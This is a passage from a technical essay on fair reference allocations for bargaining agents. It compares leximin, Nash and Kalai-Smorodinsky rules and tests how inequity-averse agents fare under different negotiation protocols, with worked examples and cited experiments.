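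Leximin can also violate the stronger form. Suppose the best feasible deal is (1,3) and the agents can throw payoff away. If (2,2) also becomes feasible, leximin selects it and agent 2's payoff falls from 3 to 2. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) characterises leximin by Pareto optimality, anonymity (a stronger version of symmetry) and only a restricted form of monotonicity.

### Defining and computing leximin

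Maximin ranks allocations only by their smallest payoff. It therefore ranks (2,2,5), (2,3,3) and (2,2,2) equally, even though (2,2,2) wastes payoff. Leximin sorts each allocation from the smallest payoff to the largest and compares the sorted lists entry by entry until they differ. The first entries of (2,2,5) and (2,3,3) are both 2, but the second entries are 2 and 3, so leximin ranks (2,3,3) higher, despite its smaller total.

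*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) connects this ordering to individual deals. A Pigou-Dalton transfer moves payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one and narrows the gap without changing the total. Every such transfer is a leximin improvement, and so is every deal that raises the smallest payoff among its participants. The participants can check whether a deal does this without knowing anyone else's payoff. But a deal among well-off agents does not raise the payoff of the worst-off agent in the whole group.

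A closed and bounded feasible set always has a leximin point. If the set is also convex, there is only one. Suppose two different allocations tie for best. Their average is feasible because the set is convex. The two allocations have the same smallest payoff, and an agent gets that payoff in the average only if it gets it in both. If different agents get the smallest payoff in the two allocations, fewer agents get it in the average, so the average ranks higher under leximin, which contradicts the assumption that the two are best. If the same agents get it in both, the same argument applies to the remaining agents. Because the allocations differ somewhere, the argument eventually reaches a contradiction.

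This reasoning also underlies the algorithm, which Driesen sets out for convex sets:

1. Find the largest t such that every agent can get at least t.
2. For each agent, check whether its payoff can rise above t while all the others keep at least t. Fix the payoffs of those that cannot rise.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents, holding the fixed payoffs constant, until no agent is left.

Suppose three agents send data over two shared links, and their payoffs equal their data rates. Agents 1 and 2 share a link with capacity 4, agents 2 and 3 share one with capacity 8, and agent 1's own equipment limits it to 1. In the first round t is 1, and only agent 1 is stuck. In the second round agents 2 and 3 both reach 3, which fills the first link, so agent 2 is stuck. In the third round agent 3 takes the remaining capacity of the second link and reaches 5, so the leximin point is (1,3,5). Engineers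 call this max-min fairness. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) notes that it is a long-standing standard for network routing and bandwidth allocation.

When the constraints are linear, as here, each round takes one linear program to find t and another for each remaining agent. The check in step 2 is needed because a solver may return an allocation in which an agent gets exactly t even though it could get more, and fixing that agent too early would give the wrong answer.

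Leximin also has a property that Driesen calls consistency, which is useful when agents come and go. If agent 1 takes its payoff of 1 and leaves, solving the problem again for the other two still gives (3,5).

Leximin can leave ties on a set that is not convex. In Bach or Stravinsky without a shared coin, for example, the only deals are (3,2) and (2,3), and leximin ranks them equally. The algorithm also fails here, because each agent can get more than 2 in one of the deals, so step 2 fixes neither agent, even though they cannot both get more than 2 at once.

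Without joint lotteries, the running example has only the two deals (2,2) and (4,1). Leximin still selects (2,2), but the product of payoffs is 4 in both deals, so the Nash rule no longer gives a single reference. Leximin applied to fractions of best gains also produces a tie, because the deals become (0.5,1) and (1,0.5). In *ナッシュ交渉問題におけるImai解の公理化*, a Japanese paper on axioms for this last rule, 長久 and 田中 (2000) accept that it may return several points. They treat the final payoffs as uncertain and assume that each player judges a set of points by its worst case. An agent's utility function needs a single r, so the designer has to add a tie-breaking rule or allow joint lotteries.

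### Why leximin can serve better than equality

Suppose the only feasible deals are (1,1) and (1,3). If agent 1 is envious and its reference point is equal payoffs, its utility is 1 at (1,1) and 1 − 2α_1 at (1,3). It prefers (1,1), even though its own payoff is the same in both deals and agent 2 gets two units less. Philosophers call this levelling down. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* uses a form of the utility in which each unit gained by the agent ahead lowers the utility of the agent behind by α.

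The leximin point is (1,3). If agent 1 uses this as its reference in the proportional formula from the previous section, its utility at (1,3) is 1. At (1,1), agent 1 gets all of its reference payoff while agent 2 gets a third of its own, so agent 1 counts as ahead and its utility is 1 − 2β_1/3. Agent 1 now prefers (1,3) to (1,1) if its guilt weight β_1 is positive, and is indifferent if β_1 is zero.

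Any efficient reference gives this protection. There is no penalty at r, and a deal that gives no agent more than r does cannot give any agent a higher utility. If the designer started from equality, leximin is the natural replacement, because it keeps equal payoffs when they are efficient and improves on them when they are not. Driesen shows that Pareto optimality prevents the waste. Without it, leximin's other axioms (anonymity, individual monotonicity and consistency) also allow rules that cap every leximin payoff at a common ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, the agents on the shared links would get (1,2,2).

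Some waste can remain even when the reference allocation is efficient. For example, an envious agent 2 that compares payoffs with the reference (2,2) can prefer no deal to (4,1).

### Dependence on units, and normalising

Leximin compares payoffs between agents, so its result depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs. Doubling agent 2's payoffs moves the leximin point from (2,2) to the fair coin's deal, which is (3,1.5) in the old units, so agent 2 loses half an old unit just because the units changed. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by any k between 1 and 4 puts the leximin point at the deal where agent 2 gets 6/(2 + k) in the old units. At k = 4 this deal is (4,1). Every point on the frontier is therefore the leximin point for some choice of units, so if a designer chooses the units arbitrarily, the reference is arbitrary too.

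People also disagree about which units to use when judging whether a split is equal. *Fixation of inequality and emergence of the equal split norm* (Kamijo, 2023) describes an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets. One would receive $20 for winning and the other $5. Equal chances require a 50:50 split, but equal expected winnings require 20 tickets for the person with the larger prize and 80 for the other. People tended to favour the standard that suited them, and about 22 per cent of the pairs who knew both prizes ran out of time without a deal.

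Applying the same increasing transformation to both agents' payoffs does not change leximin's choice. For example, replacing both payoffs with their square roots does not affect which of two deals leximin prefers, because the order of the payoffs stays the same. Mori (2017), in *Characterization of the lexicographic egalitarian solution in the two-person bargaining problem*, builds on this property as an axiom.

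The usual remedy for dependence on units is to divide each agent's payoff by that agent's best attainable gain before applying leximin. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, proved that this normalised version is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and adapted forms of independence and monotonicity. Goel and Krishnaswamy point out that it coincides with Kalai-Smorodinsky for two agents, so in the running example it gives (3,1.5) whatever the units.

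With three or more agents, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and normalised leximin can differ. In Goel and Krishnaswamy's example, each of three agents could get 1 by leaving the others nothing, and two compromises give (0.6,0.6,0.6) and (0.6,0.6,0.7). Kalai-Smorodinsky selects the first because it requires all agents to get the same fraction of their maximum, while normalised leximin selects the second.

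Normalising replaces the assumption of a common unit with the assumption that agents are equally well off when they get equal fractions of their best gains. This is reasonable if the best gains measure the same thing for everyone, such as having all of one's jobs processed. It is harder to defend if one company could make 1,000 from a partnership and the other 10, because a division of 500 and 5 would count as equal. The best gains must also come from a fixed and credible list of options, since adding an extreme option changes the reference.

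The Nash solution also doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, but it does depend on attitudes to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both payoffs are linear in the tariff, the Nash solution sets it at 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. A Nash reference therefore gives more risk-averse parties less of whatever is being divided. This may predict the outcome of hard bargaining well, but it is an odd standard of fairness.

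### Contribution, need and prior entitlement

All of these rules use only the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point. Two negotiations that match on both therefore get the same solution, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. The solution doesn't depend on who did the work, who is in need or who was promised what unless the designer adds that information. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) discusses three principles for a fair outcome in negotiation: equity, which makes outcomes proportional to what each party invested; equality; and need.

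Weights are a simple way to include such claims. In another paper, Driesen developed a weighted leximin because equal treatment leaves no room for differences in skill, effort or commitment. With two agents, it maximises the smaller of v_1/w_1 and v_2/w_2 and then, if possible, the larger. Kıbrıs describes a weighted Nash rule, in which the exponent on each agent's gain represents that agent's bargaining power.

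The two methods can give different references for the same weights. If agent 1 contributed twice as much as agent 2, weighted leximin makes the payoffs proportional to the contributions and gives (3,1.5). The Nash rule with powers of 2/3 and 1/3 gives (4,1). A specification is therefore incomplete if it includes the contribution weights but not the method.

The desired ratio may also be infeasible. If the contributions were 5 to 1, no efficient deal would match them, and weighted leximin would return (4,1). The designer should use that point as r, because if r were (5,1), agent 1 would count as behind even at (4,1), the best deal it could get.

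Prior entitlement is harder to handle because people's sense of what they are owed changes as they bargain. Kamijo models this with a loss-averse utility, in which falling one unit short of an entitlement hurts λ times as much as exceeding it by one unit pleases. Entitlements are stable if the Nash solution, calculated with these utilities, gives each party exactly what they felt entitled to.

Suppose two people divide 10, get nothing if they disagree, and both have λ = 2. If their entitlements are 8 and 2, receiving those amounts is worth 16 and 4 more to them than disagreement, and the product of these gains is 64. At a split of 7 and 3, the gains are 14 and 5 and their product is 70, so the entitlements are not stable. If the entitlements are instead 6 and 4, the product is 96 at that split and only 90 at the equal split, and the entitlements are stable. When utility is linear apart from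 loss aversion and both people have the same λ, a division is stable if the larger share is at most λ times the smaller. Kamijo calls the general result the inequality cap theorem.

Under the same definition, only (3,1.5) is stable in the running example without loss aversion (λ = 1). Once λ reaches 2, every point on the frontier is stable, including (2,2) and (4,1), so stability no longer narrows the choice among them. Stability indicates which references would survive repeated bargaining, but these can include unfair ones.

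Kamijo narrows the choice by defining a distribution norm as a division that is stable for every combination of the players' loss aversion levels. Kamijo proves that the equal split, which is also the Nash solution, is the only such norm when two people with equal disagreement payoffs divide a fixed sum. In the running example, the same requirement selects (3, 1.5), so the argument does not support equal payoffs when the total varies.

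Past deals can also perpetuate poor treatment. Kamijo describes three people who bargain over a sum of 1 and adjust their entitlements after each bargain. Two have λ = 2 and feel entitled to 0.5, and the third has λ = 4 and feels entitled to 0.4. The third never gets more than 0.4, however often they bargain. An agent that takes its reference from past deals would reproduce this pattern.

In an experiment by Takeuchi and colleagues, which Kamijo reanalyses, participants first earned their disagreement payoffs through effort, then bargained in pairs over a multiple of their combined earnings. Afterwards, participants said they preferred a proportional division, but their agreements were more equal than that. In the 53 agreements where one person had earned four times as much as the other, the median ratio of their gains was 2.75. Where one had earned eight times as much, the median was about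 2. A strictly proportional reference would thus overstate the inequality that people accept in practice.

A contribution-based reference is most defensible when the parties chose how much to contribute, the contributions produced the surplus, and both sides can measure them. It is weaker when one agent contributed more only because its owner gave it more resources. Need is a suitable basis when the allocation is meant to relieve it and someone other than the claimant can verify it. Prior entitlement requires a contract or an accepted practice that both parties know about. If the entitlement is only to keep what each party already had, the disagreement point already accounts for it, and it does not determine how to divide the gains.

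### How much priority the worst-off should have

The case for leximin as a standard is based on the idea, which Driesen traces to Rawls, that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit those who have less. Leximin never lowers the worst-off agent's payoff to raise the payoffs of agents who are already better off. Maximizing the sum of payoffs can do this, as when it selects (4,1).

The objection to leximin is that it puts no limit on what others must give up to help the worst-off agent. If (100,1.9) replaces (4,1) in the running example, the leximin point is still (2,2), so agent 1 gives up 98 units to spare agent 2 a loss of 0.1. The Nash solution is (100,1.9), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (95.2,1.9).

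Using this reference in an agent's utility can do more damage than the leximin rule itself. With (2,2) as the reference, agent 2 trails by 98.1 at (100,1.9), so an envy weight of just 0.02 makes it prefer no deal to a payoff of 1.9. The leximin rule, by contrast, ranks (100,1.9) far above disagreement.

Side payments can remove the conflict. If agent 1 could give agent 2 even 0.2 units, the result would be (99.8,2.1), which leximin prefers to (2,2). The objection is therefore strongest when the agents cannot transfer payoff, as with medical treatment or a fixed choice between two technical standards.

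In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) examine such a case, in which two patients need the only ventilator. Suppose it multiplies a patient's chance of survival by 1.5 and the patients' chances without it are 0.2 and 0.6. Treating the weaker patient gives (0.3,0.6) and treating the stronger one gives (0.2,0.9). Leximin selects the first option, although its average chance of survival is 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the second. Echenique and colleagues observe that hospitals normally give more priority to the worst-off, but that crisis guidelines, including New York State's for ventilators, aim to save the most lives.

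If this is programmed as a switch that maximises the average when welfare is below some threshold and the smallest payoff when it is above, the rule can contradict itself. In this example, with a threshold of 0.4, maximising the average produces a welfare level of 0.55, which does not count as a crisis, so the switch should have maximised the smallest payoff. But maximising the smallest payoff produces 0.3, which does count as a crisis, so the switch should have maximised the average.

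Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the weights to match the welfare level they produce. In their simplest version, welfare v satisfies v = (1 − v) · average + v · smallest payoff. Treating the stronger patient then scores 0.41 and treating the weaker one 0.39. If the patients' initial chances are 0.5 and 0.6 instead, treating the stronger patient scores 0.58 and treating the weaker one 0.63, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. They also analyse the opposite pattern, in which concern for the worst-off grows as conditions worsen, and cite governments that shifted education spending toward vulnerable students during crises.

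A fixed weight is easier to specify when conditions are stable. If the designer scores deals by (1 − ρ) times the average payoff plus ρ times the smallest, (2,2) beats (4,1) once ρ exceeds 1/3, but beats (100,1.9) only if ρ exceeds 0.998. The resulting reference still favours the worst-off agent when the other agent's loss is moderate, but both agents' payoffs must be measured in a common unit.

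## Checking what bargaining then yields

Two agents can share a reference allocation and still agree on a different one. The reference determines where each agent's penalty is zero, but the agreement also depends on the agents' weights and on the protocol (the rules for who may propose, who may refuse and what follows a refusal). The designer therefore has to work out the equilibrium for the protocol and weights the agents will use. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations here take equal payoffs as the reference and assume the agents know each other's payoffs and weights.

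### One take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose agent 1 is the proposer in an ultimatum game over a pie of size 1. By the acceptance rule given earlier, the smallest share agent 2 accepts is α_2/(1 + 2α_2). This minimum is one third for α_2 = 1 and four ninths for α_2 = 4, and it never reaches one half. A proposer with a guilt weight below one half offers the minimum.

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi that puts people's average envy weight at 0.533 and their average guilt weight at 0.326. With these weights, the proposer would offer about 26 per cent, well below the usual experimental offers of 40 to 50 per cent. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, this gap can arise because some proposers have guilt weights above one half and offer an equal split, while others offer more than the minimum because they do not know how envious the responder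 is.

In the running example, agent 1 can propose any point on the frontier, using a joint lottery if necessary. Agent 2 still refuses anything below α_2/(1 + α_2) of agent 1's payoff, so the most that a selfish agent 1 can secure on the frontier is

v_1 = 6(1 + α_2)/(1 + 3α_2), up to a maximum of 4

Agent 1 gets 4 if α_2 is 1/3 or less, 3 if α_2 = 1, and about 2.3 if α_2 = 4. As agent 2's envy, α_2, grows without limit, agent 1's payoff approaches 2 but never reaches it, so agent 2's refusals alone never lead to the leximin point, (2,2).

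Agent 1's own guilt leads it to propose (2,2) only if β_1 exceeds 2/3, because it then prefers (2,2) to any other deal. Below that threshold, guilt lowers agent 1's utility without changing its offer.

The result also depends on which deals agent 1 can propose. Without lotteries, agent 1 must choose between (4,1) and (2,2), and it proposes (2,2) when α_2 exceeds 1/3. With α_2 = 0.5, agent 1 gets 2 without lotteries and 3.6 with them. Here, the intermediate deals that lotteries allow make the agreement less equal.

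If agent 2 makes the offer instead, it proposes (2,2), its best point on the frontier, and agent 1 accepts. Two selfish agents would reach the same agreement, so an evaluator who sees only the agreement cannot tell whether the fairness term had any effect.

Uncertainty about the weights can also prevent a deal. Suppose a selfish agent 1 believes that α_2 is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Both types would accept (3,1.5), which gives agent 1 a payoff of 3. Proposing (4,1) gives it 4(1 − q) on average, because the envious type refuses. If q is below 1/4, agent 1 proposes (4,1), and both agents get nothing with probability q. Uncertainty about the payoffs creates a similar risk.

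### Choosing at the same time

In the original form of the running example, the agents choose B or S simultaneously, so nobody makes an offer. Envy and guilt swap roles in this protocol.

If α_2 exceeds 1/3, agent 2's utility when both choose B is negative, so agent 2 does better by choosing S whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then chooses S too, and the leximin point (2,2) is the only equilibrium. In the ultimatum game with lotteries, the same envy weight would only reduce agent 1's payoff somewhat.

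Guilt is less reliable. If β_1 = 0.8 and agent 2 is selfish, both agents prefer (2,2) to (4,1). But both choosing B is still an equilibrium, because agent 1's utility there is 1.6 and switching alone would reduce it to zero. Agents that share a reference and both prefer it can therefore still end up at (4,1) if each expects the other to choose B.

### Alternating offers

Most negotiations allow counteroffers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts. Each round of delay makes a deal worth less to both agents, multiplying its value by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The standard solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out when the time came.

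With selfish agents, the proposer offers just enough to make the responder indifferent between accepting and waiting to propose next, and the responder accepts immediately. If the proposer keeps x, the responder gets 1 − x now or x in the next round, discounted by δ, so 1 − x = δx and x = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets two thirds when δ = 0.5 and about 53 per cent when δ = 0.9.

Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, solve this game for two agents with the same Fehr-Schmidt weights and the same discount factor. If β exceeds one half, both agents prefer an equal split to having more, and they agree on it immediately, however envious they are. If β is below one half, the first proposer keeps

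x = (1 + α − βδ)/(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β))

which is the same as

x = 1/2 + (1 − δ)/(2[1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β)])

In the second form, a higher α increases the denominator and moves the division toward equality, because an envious responder is less willing to accept a small share. A higher β reduces the denominator and makes the division less equal. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, but guilt makes the proposer's larger share less attractive. This makes refusing worth less, so the current proposer can demand more.

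A small increase in guilt (β) moves the division only δ times as far as an equal increase in envy (α), and in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel when α = δβ, which gives Rubinstein's division. The division is less equal than Rubinstein's only if α is below δβ. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by assuming that β is no larger than α, but a designer who gives agents more guilt than envy could cause it.

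| α | β | First proposer's share, δ = 0.5 | First proposer's share, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The fourth row, with δ = 0.5, can serve as a check. The proposer keeps 0.581 and leads by 0.161, so its utility is 0.581 − 0.4 × 0.161 = 0.516. The responder gets 0.419, and its utility is 0.419 − 0.161 = 0.258. Refusing and proposing next would be worth the same to the responder, 0.5 × 0.516 = 0.258.

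In the last column, even selfish agents come close to an equal split because they are patient and the problem is symmetric. A near-equal split there is therefore not evidence that the fairness term had an effect.

The result assumes that agents know each other's preferences. At β = 1/2 there are several equilibria, some with equal splits and some with unequal ones. Kohler and Schlag also extend the formula to agents whose weights and discount factors differ slightly. An agent's own envy then increases its share and its guilt reduces it, which gives each designer a reason to exaggerate the envy weight α.

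Their theorem doesn't cover the running example, because no deal on the example's frontier gives agent 1 less than 2, but the same reasoning about indifference works there. Suppose δ = 0.9, agent 1 is selfish and proposes first, and agent 2 has an envy weight of 0.5. On its turn, agent 2 can propose its favourite deal, (2,2), and agent 1 will accept. Waiting for that deal is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to agent 2, so agent 1's first proposal must give agent 2 a utility of at least 1.8. On the frontier, agent 2's utility is 4.5 − 1.25v_1, so agent 1 can keep at most 2.16. Agent 1 accepts (2,2) when agent 2 proposes it, because waiting a round for 2.16 would be worth only 0.9 × 2.16 ≈ 1.94.

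The next table compares the protocols. Agent 1 is selfish throughout.

| Protocol | α_2 = 0 | α_2 = 0.5 | α_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 makes one offer | (4, 1) | (3.6, 1.2) | (3, 1.5) |
| Alternating offers, agent 1 first, δ = 0.9 | (3.16, 1.42) | (2.16, 1.92) | (2.1, 1.95) |
| Simultaneous choice | (4, 1), (2, 2) or (1.33, 0.67) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 2 makes one offer | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

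With alternating offers, as the agents become more patient, the agreement converges to (2,2) if the envy weight is at least 1/3 and to the Nash solution, (3,1.5), if the agents are selfish. In this example, changing who can make a counteroffer moves the agreement further than doubling agent 2's envy weight from 0.5 to 1.

### Three or more agents

A responder in a two-agent game can always prevent an unequal deal by refusing it. With more agents, the others may be able to make the deal anyway, in which case an agent that cares about fairness loses much of its influence.

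Fehr and Schmidt show this for a market in which several proposers compete for one responder. Each proposer offers the responder a share of a pie, and the responder accepts or rejects the highest offer. In equilibrium the responder gets the whole pie, as it would if everyone were selfish.

The arithmetic for two proposers shows why. Suppose the rival offers s, with s at least one half. A proposer that loses gets nothing and has utility −α/2. If it offers very slightly more and wins, it keeps 1 − s, trails the responder by 2s − 1 and leads its rival by 1 − s. Winning therefore raises its utility by about (1 − s)(1 + α − β/2). This is positive for every s below 1, so each proposer wants to outbid the other until the offer reaches 1. Envy strengthens this incentive, because losing leaves a proposer behind both of the others. Neither proposer can make the outcome equal by bidding less.

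Breitmoser and Tan (2011), in *Ultimata Bargaining*, tested this kind of competition with the roles reversed. Three people divide €24. Two of them simultaneously state the least they will accept, and a randomly chosen proposer then needs to meet at least one of these demands to reach a deal. If the proposer meets neither, there is a 95 per cent chance of a new round and a 5 per cent chance that everyone gets nothing. Since the proposer needs only the partner who demands less, the two should undercut each other until both demand zero. Breitmoser and Tan prove that this happens with selfish players, and with inequity-averse players if both weights are below 2/3 in the normalised form of the utility.

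The 60 participants behaved differently, most often demanding €8, an equal share. Their average demand stabilised at about €8.35 over ten games. In the statistical estimates for experienced players, the proposer kept about €12.60, the person with the lower demand got €7.67 and the other still got €3.82. Undercutting would have helped, because reducing a demand from €8 to €7.90 raised its chance of being the lower one from 55 to 72 per cent.

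Breitmoser and Tan conclude that people treated €8 as a reference point and felt anything below it as a loss. The linear envy and guilt terms in Fehr-Schmidt utilities cannot produce the restraint people showed. Software agents with these utilities that play the equilibrium would bid each other down to nothing, so a designer cannot infer from human results that such agents will share.

Competition can threaten an agreement at the reference point, and so can leaving a third agent without a say. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, Schwaninger (2021) had pairs of people divide 72 points between themselves and a passive third person. Each pair could exchange as many numerical offers as they liked for two minutes but could not talk, and all three people got nothing if the pair failed to agree.

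In rounds 6 to 20, 17 of 720 negotiations failed. The bargainers often disadvantaged the third person but did not always exclude them. The third person got nothing in 35 per cent of the agreements and exactly a third of the points in about 24 per cent. Their average share was about 16 per cent. When the third person got something, the two bargainers split the rest equally in 94 per cent of cases. Of the 890 counteroffers that raised the third person's share, only 31 reduced the sender's own share by more than the other bargainer's.

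Pairwise comparisons account for this pattern. Someone who gives to the third person alone reduces one gap but falls behind the other bargainer. Schwaninger applied the Nash solution to the bargainers' Fehr-Schmidt utilities and found that it always gives the two bargainers equal payoffs. Whether the third person gets anything depends on both guilt weights:

- The third person gets nothing if β_1 + β_2 is at most 1 + 0.75β_1β_2.
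- The three people get equal shares if β_1 + β_2 is at least 4/3.
- Between these limits, the third person gets a smaller share than the bargainers.

Two bargainers with guilt weights of 0.6 therefore leave the third person with nothing. So do bargainers with weights of 0.45 and 0.7, even though the second would prefer equal shares for all three. If the second weight rises to 0.9, all three get equal shares, because the bargainer with the stronger preference prevails. This model explained the negotiated transfers better than one based on the Bolton-Ockenfels utility, which compares each person only with the average. A designer who wants bargaining agents to respect an absent party's share could make that share a constraint on any deal, so that it wouldn't depend on the agents' guilt weights.

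### The multimatum

In the ultimatum game, the proposer gets most of the benefit. Echenique and Núñez propose a protocol for two players, the multimatum, that removes this advantage. Instead of single deals, the players propose sets of deals:

1. Player 1 proposes a set of possible outcomes.
2. Player 2 either picks an outcome from it, which ends the game, or rejects the set.
3. After a rejection, player 2 proposes another set, which must be at least as large as the first.
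4. Player 1 must pick an outcome from this second set.

The size rule restrains both players. If player 1 offers only a few outcomes, player 2 can reply with an equally small set chosen to suit itself. Player 1 does better by offering a larger set from which player 2 will pick something acceptable to both.

Echenique and Núñez measure how well an outcome treats a player by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the player considers no better. A compromise is an outcome that maximizes the lower of the two players' fractions. They prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the multimatum leads to a compromise and that every compromise can be reached this way. The result requires that, at a compromise, each player would prefer some slightly different outcome. Whoever enforces the rules need not know the players' preferences, but the players must know each other's.

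This compromise is generally not the leximin point of the payoffs. In the running example, suppose the players can propose any set of points in the triangle and measure a set's size by its area. Two selfish agents then reach (3,1.5). If agent 2 has an envy weight of 1, they reach about (2.67,1.67), which is closer to (2,2) than what agent 1 would propose in an ultimatum. The result is the same whichever agent starts.

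Guilt can put an agent at a disadvantage in bargaining. Echenique and Núñez consider two players who divide a dollar, may waste some of it, and have Fehr-Schmidt utilities with guilt weights below one half. The compromise is an equal split only if their guilt weights are equal. Otherwise, the player with more guilt gets the smaller share, whatever the envy weights.

For example, a player with a guilt weight of 0.4 prefers only about 8 per cent of all divisions to the equal split, while one with a weight of 0.1 prefers about 22 per cent. So by the multimatum's measure, the equal split treats the first player better, and the compromise shifts money to the second. Two agents who agree that equal payoffs are fair can therefore end up with unequal ones because one minds being ahead more than the other does.

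Echenique and Núñez show that a suitable measure can make almost any efficient outcome the compromise, so a designer who picks the measure arbitrarily has the same problem as one who picks payoff units arbitrarily. The protocol works for only two players and doesn't let either walk away. Echenique and Núñez leave a version with an outside option to future work. Envy affects bargaining largely through the threat to walk away, so adding that option could change the results for inequity-averse agents.

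### Whether inequity-averse agents survive among selfish ones

A fairness term may also fail because operators abandon it. If they keep the agents that earn the most, inequity-averse agents will disappear unless they earn as much as selfish ones. In evolutionary models of this process, each type of agent spreads according to its material payoff, while the agents themselves choose according to their utilities.

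In the ultimatum game, the survival of envious agents can depend on whether others can see their preferences. Suppose a selfish agent 1 meets agent 2 in the running example. If agent 1 can see that α_2 = 1, it proposes (3,1.5), and the envious agent earns 1.5, whereas a selfish one would earn 1. If agent 1 cannot see α_2 and envious agents are rare, it proposes (4,1), which the envious agent refuses, earning nothing. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, reviews earlier models in which success depended on visible preferences in this way. In one of them, by Kim and Lee, inequity aversion evolves when bargainers know each other's type, but the result does not hold under uncertainty.

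In Torsell's own model, agents cannot see each other's type. Two agents divide 10 units, and each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 without knowing the other's demand. Each gets what it demanded if the demands add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Selfish agents maximise their own payoff. Fair-minded agents maximise their own payoff minus α times the gap between the two payoffs, whether they are ahead or behind, with α = 0.25 in the main case.

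Each agent plays a series of 50 rounds with one randomly assigned partner. It starts with random beliefs about the partner's demands, updates them after each round and chooses the demand with the highest expected utility, a learning rule called fictitious play. Torsell simulated 100,000 such series for each pairing. The table gives the average total payoff, which would be 250 if the agents split equally in every round.

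| Agent | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded agents earn more than selfish ones with either type of partner. If types with higher payoffs always grow faster, fair-minded agents therefore eventually take over a very large population from any mixed starting point. In simulations with 200 agents, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. Selfish agents took over in the other ten, all of which began with very few fair-minded agents.

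With α = 0.25, every pairing has the same three equilibria: an equal split and the two divisions in which one agent gets 7.5 and the other 2.5. The types differ instead in how quickly they reach an equilibrium and which one they reach, both of which depend on learning.

A fair-minded agent demands 5 under a wider range of beliefs, so two of them settle on an equilibrium after about 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish agents. Until they settle, they often waste some or all of the 10 units. A fair-minded agent demands 2.5 only when nearly certain that its partner will demand 7.5. In a mixed pair, it therefore ends up with the larger share more often than its selfish partner does, in 7.2 per cent of all runs compared with 2.1 per cent.

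The fair-minded agents have time to profit from this because they learn with a long-term partner. An agent that meets a new partner for every deal, with no record of past behaviour, would not have the same opportunity. The advantage also nearly disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6, where the estimated payoffs are 222 or 223 in all four cases. Torsell notes that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion may be a disadvantage in other games. The model shows that fairness need not be a handicap, but operators would have to repeat the comparison with their own protocol and a wider range of competitors.

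### Conditions for reaching the reference

When all agents hold the same reference r, the following conditions determine whether they will agree on it.

- **The agents can actually conclude r.** If r requires a joint lottery, they need a shared random device and a way to bind each other to the result. Every agent must also get more from r than from no deal.
- **Whoever has the power to propose prefers r.** An agent that would otherwise move the deal in its own favour needs a guilt weight above the threshold derived earlier, which is 2/3 for agent 1 if r = (2,2) and 1/2 for either agent if r = (3,1.5). With r = (3,1.5), a designer who doesn't know who will propose has to set both guilt weights that high.
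- **If the agents choose simultaneously, r is the only equilibrium they can reach.** A shared preference for r is not enough. Either some agent must be envious enough to reject each of the alternatives, or the agents need a signal that tells them to coordinate on r.
- **If the design relies on envy, the proposer knows about it.** Hidden envy leads to refusals. Even when it is known, a single offer may stop short of r, so the designer should calculate the deal instead of assuming that a large α will secure the reference.
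- **Nobody can conclude a deal without the agents it disadvantages.** With three or more agents, the designer has to check whether competitors can undercut each other and whether a party to the reference has no vote.
- **The agreement changes when the fairness term is removed.** Running the same protocol with α = β = 0 gives the comparison. If selfish agents also reach r, the agreement says nothing about whether the fairness term works.

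## Obtaining the payoffs the utility needs

The equilibria in the previous section require each agent to know what the other gets from every deal. Real agents know their own payoffs at best, and have to infer the other agent's from its reports, its behavior, or information that both can see.

### What the agent has to know

An inequity-averse agent needs the other agent's payoff from each outcome, the feasible set, the disagreement point and a common scale. The table shows what happens in the running example when the agents get one of these wrong. The penalties use equal payoffs as the reference point.

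| Error | Effect on the penalty | Effect on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent assumes that the other's payoffs match its own | Neither sees a gap at (4,1), so envy and guilt have no effect | Every rule selects S by agent 2's calculation and B by agent 1's |
| The agents overlook B | None, because the gap at one deal does not depend on other deals | Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky give (2,2) instead of (3,1.5) |
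| Agent 1 would get 1 without a deal, but both assume 0 | They see no gap at (2,2), where agent 1 gains 1 less than agent 2 | Leximin gives (2,2) instead of (2.67,1.67) |
| Agent 2's payoffs should be twice as large | They see no gap at (2,2), where agent 1 trails by 2 | Leximin gives (2,2) instead of (3,1.5) |

The first error is especially damaging, because two agents that apply the same rule end up with different references.

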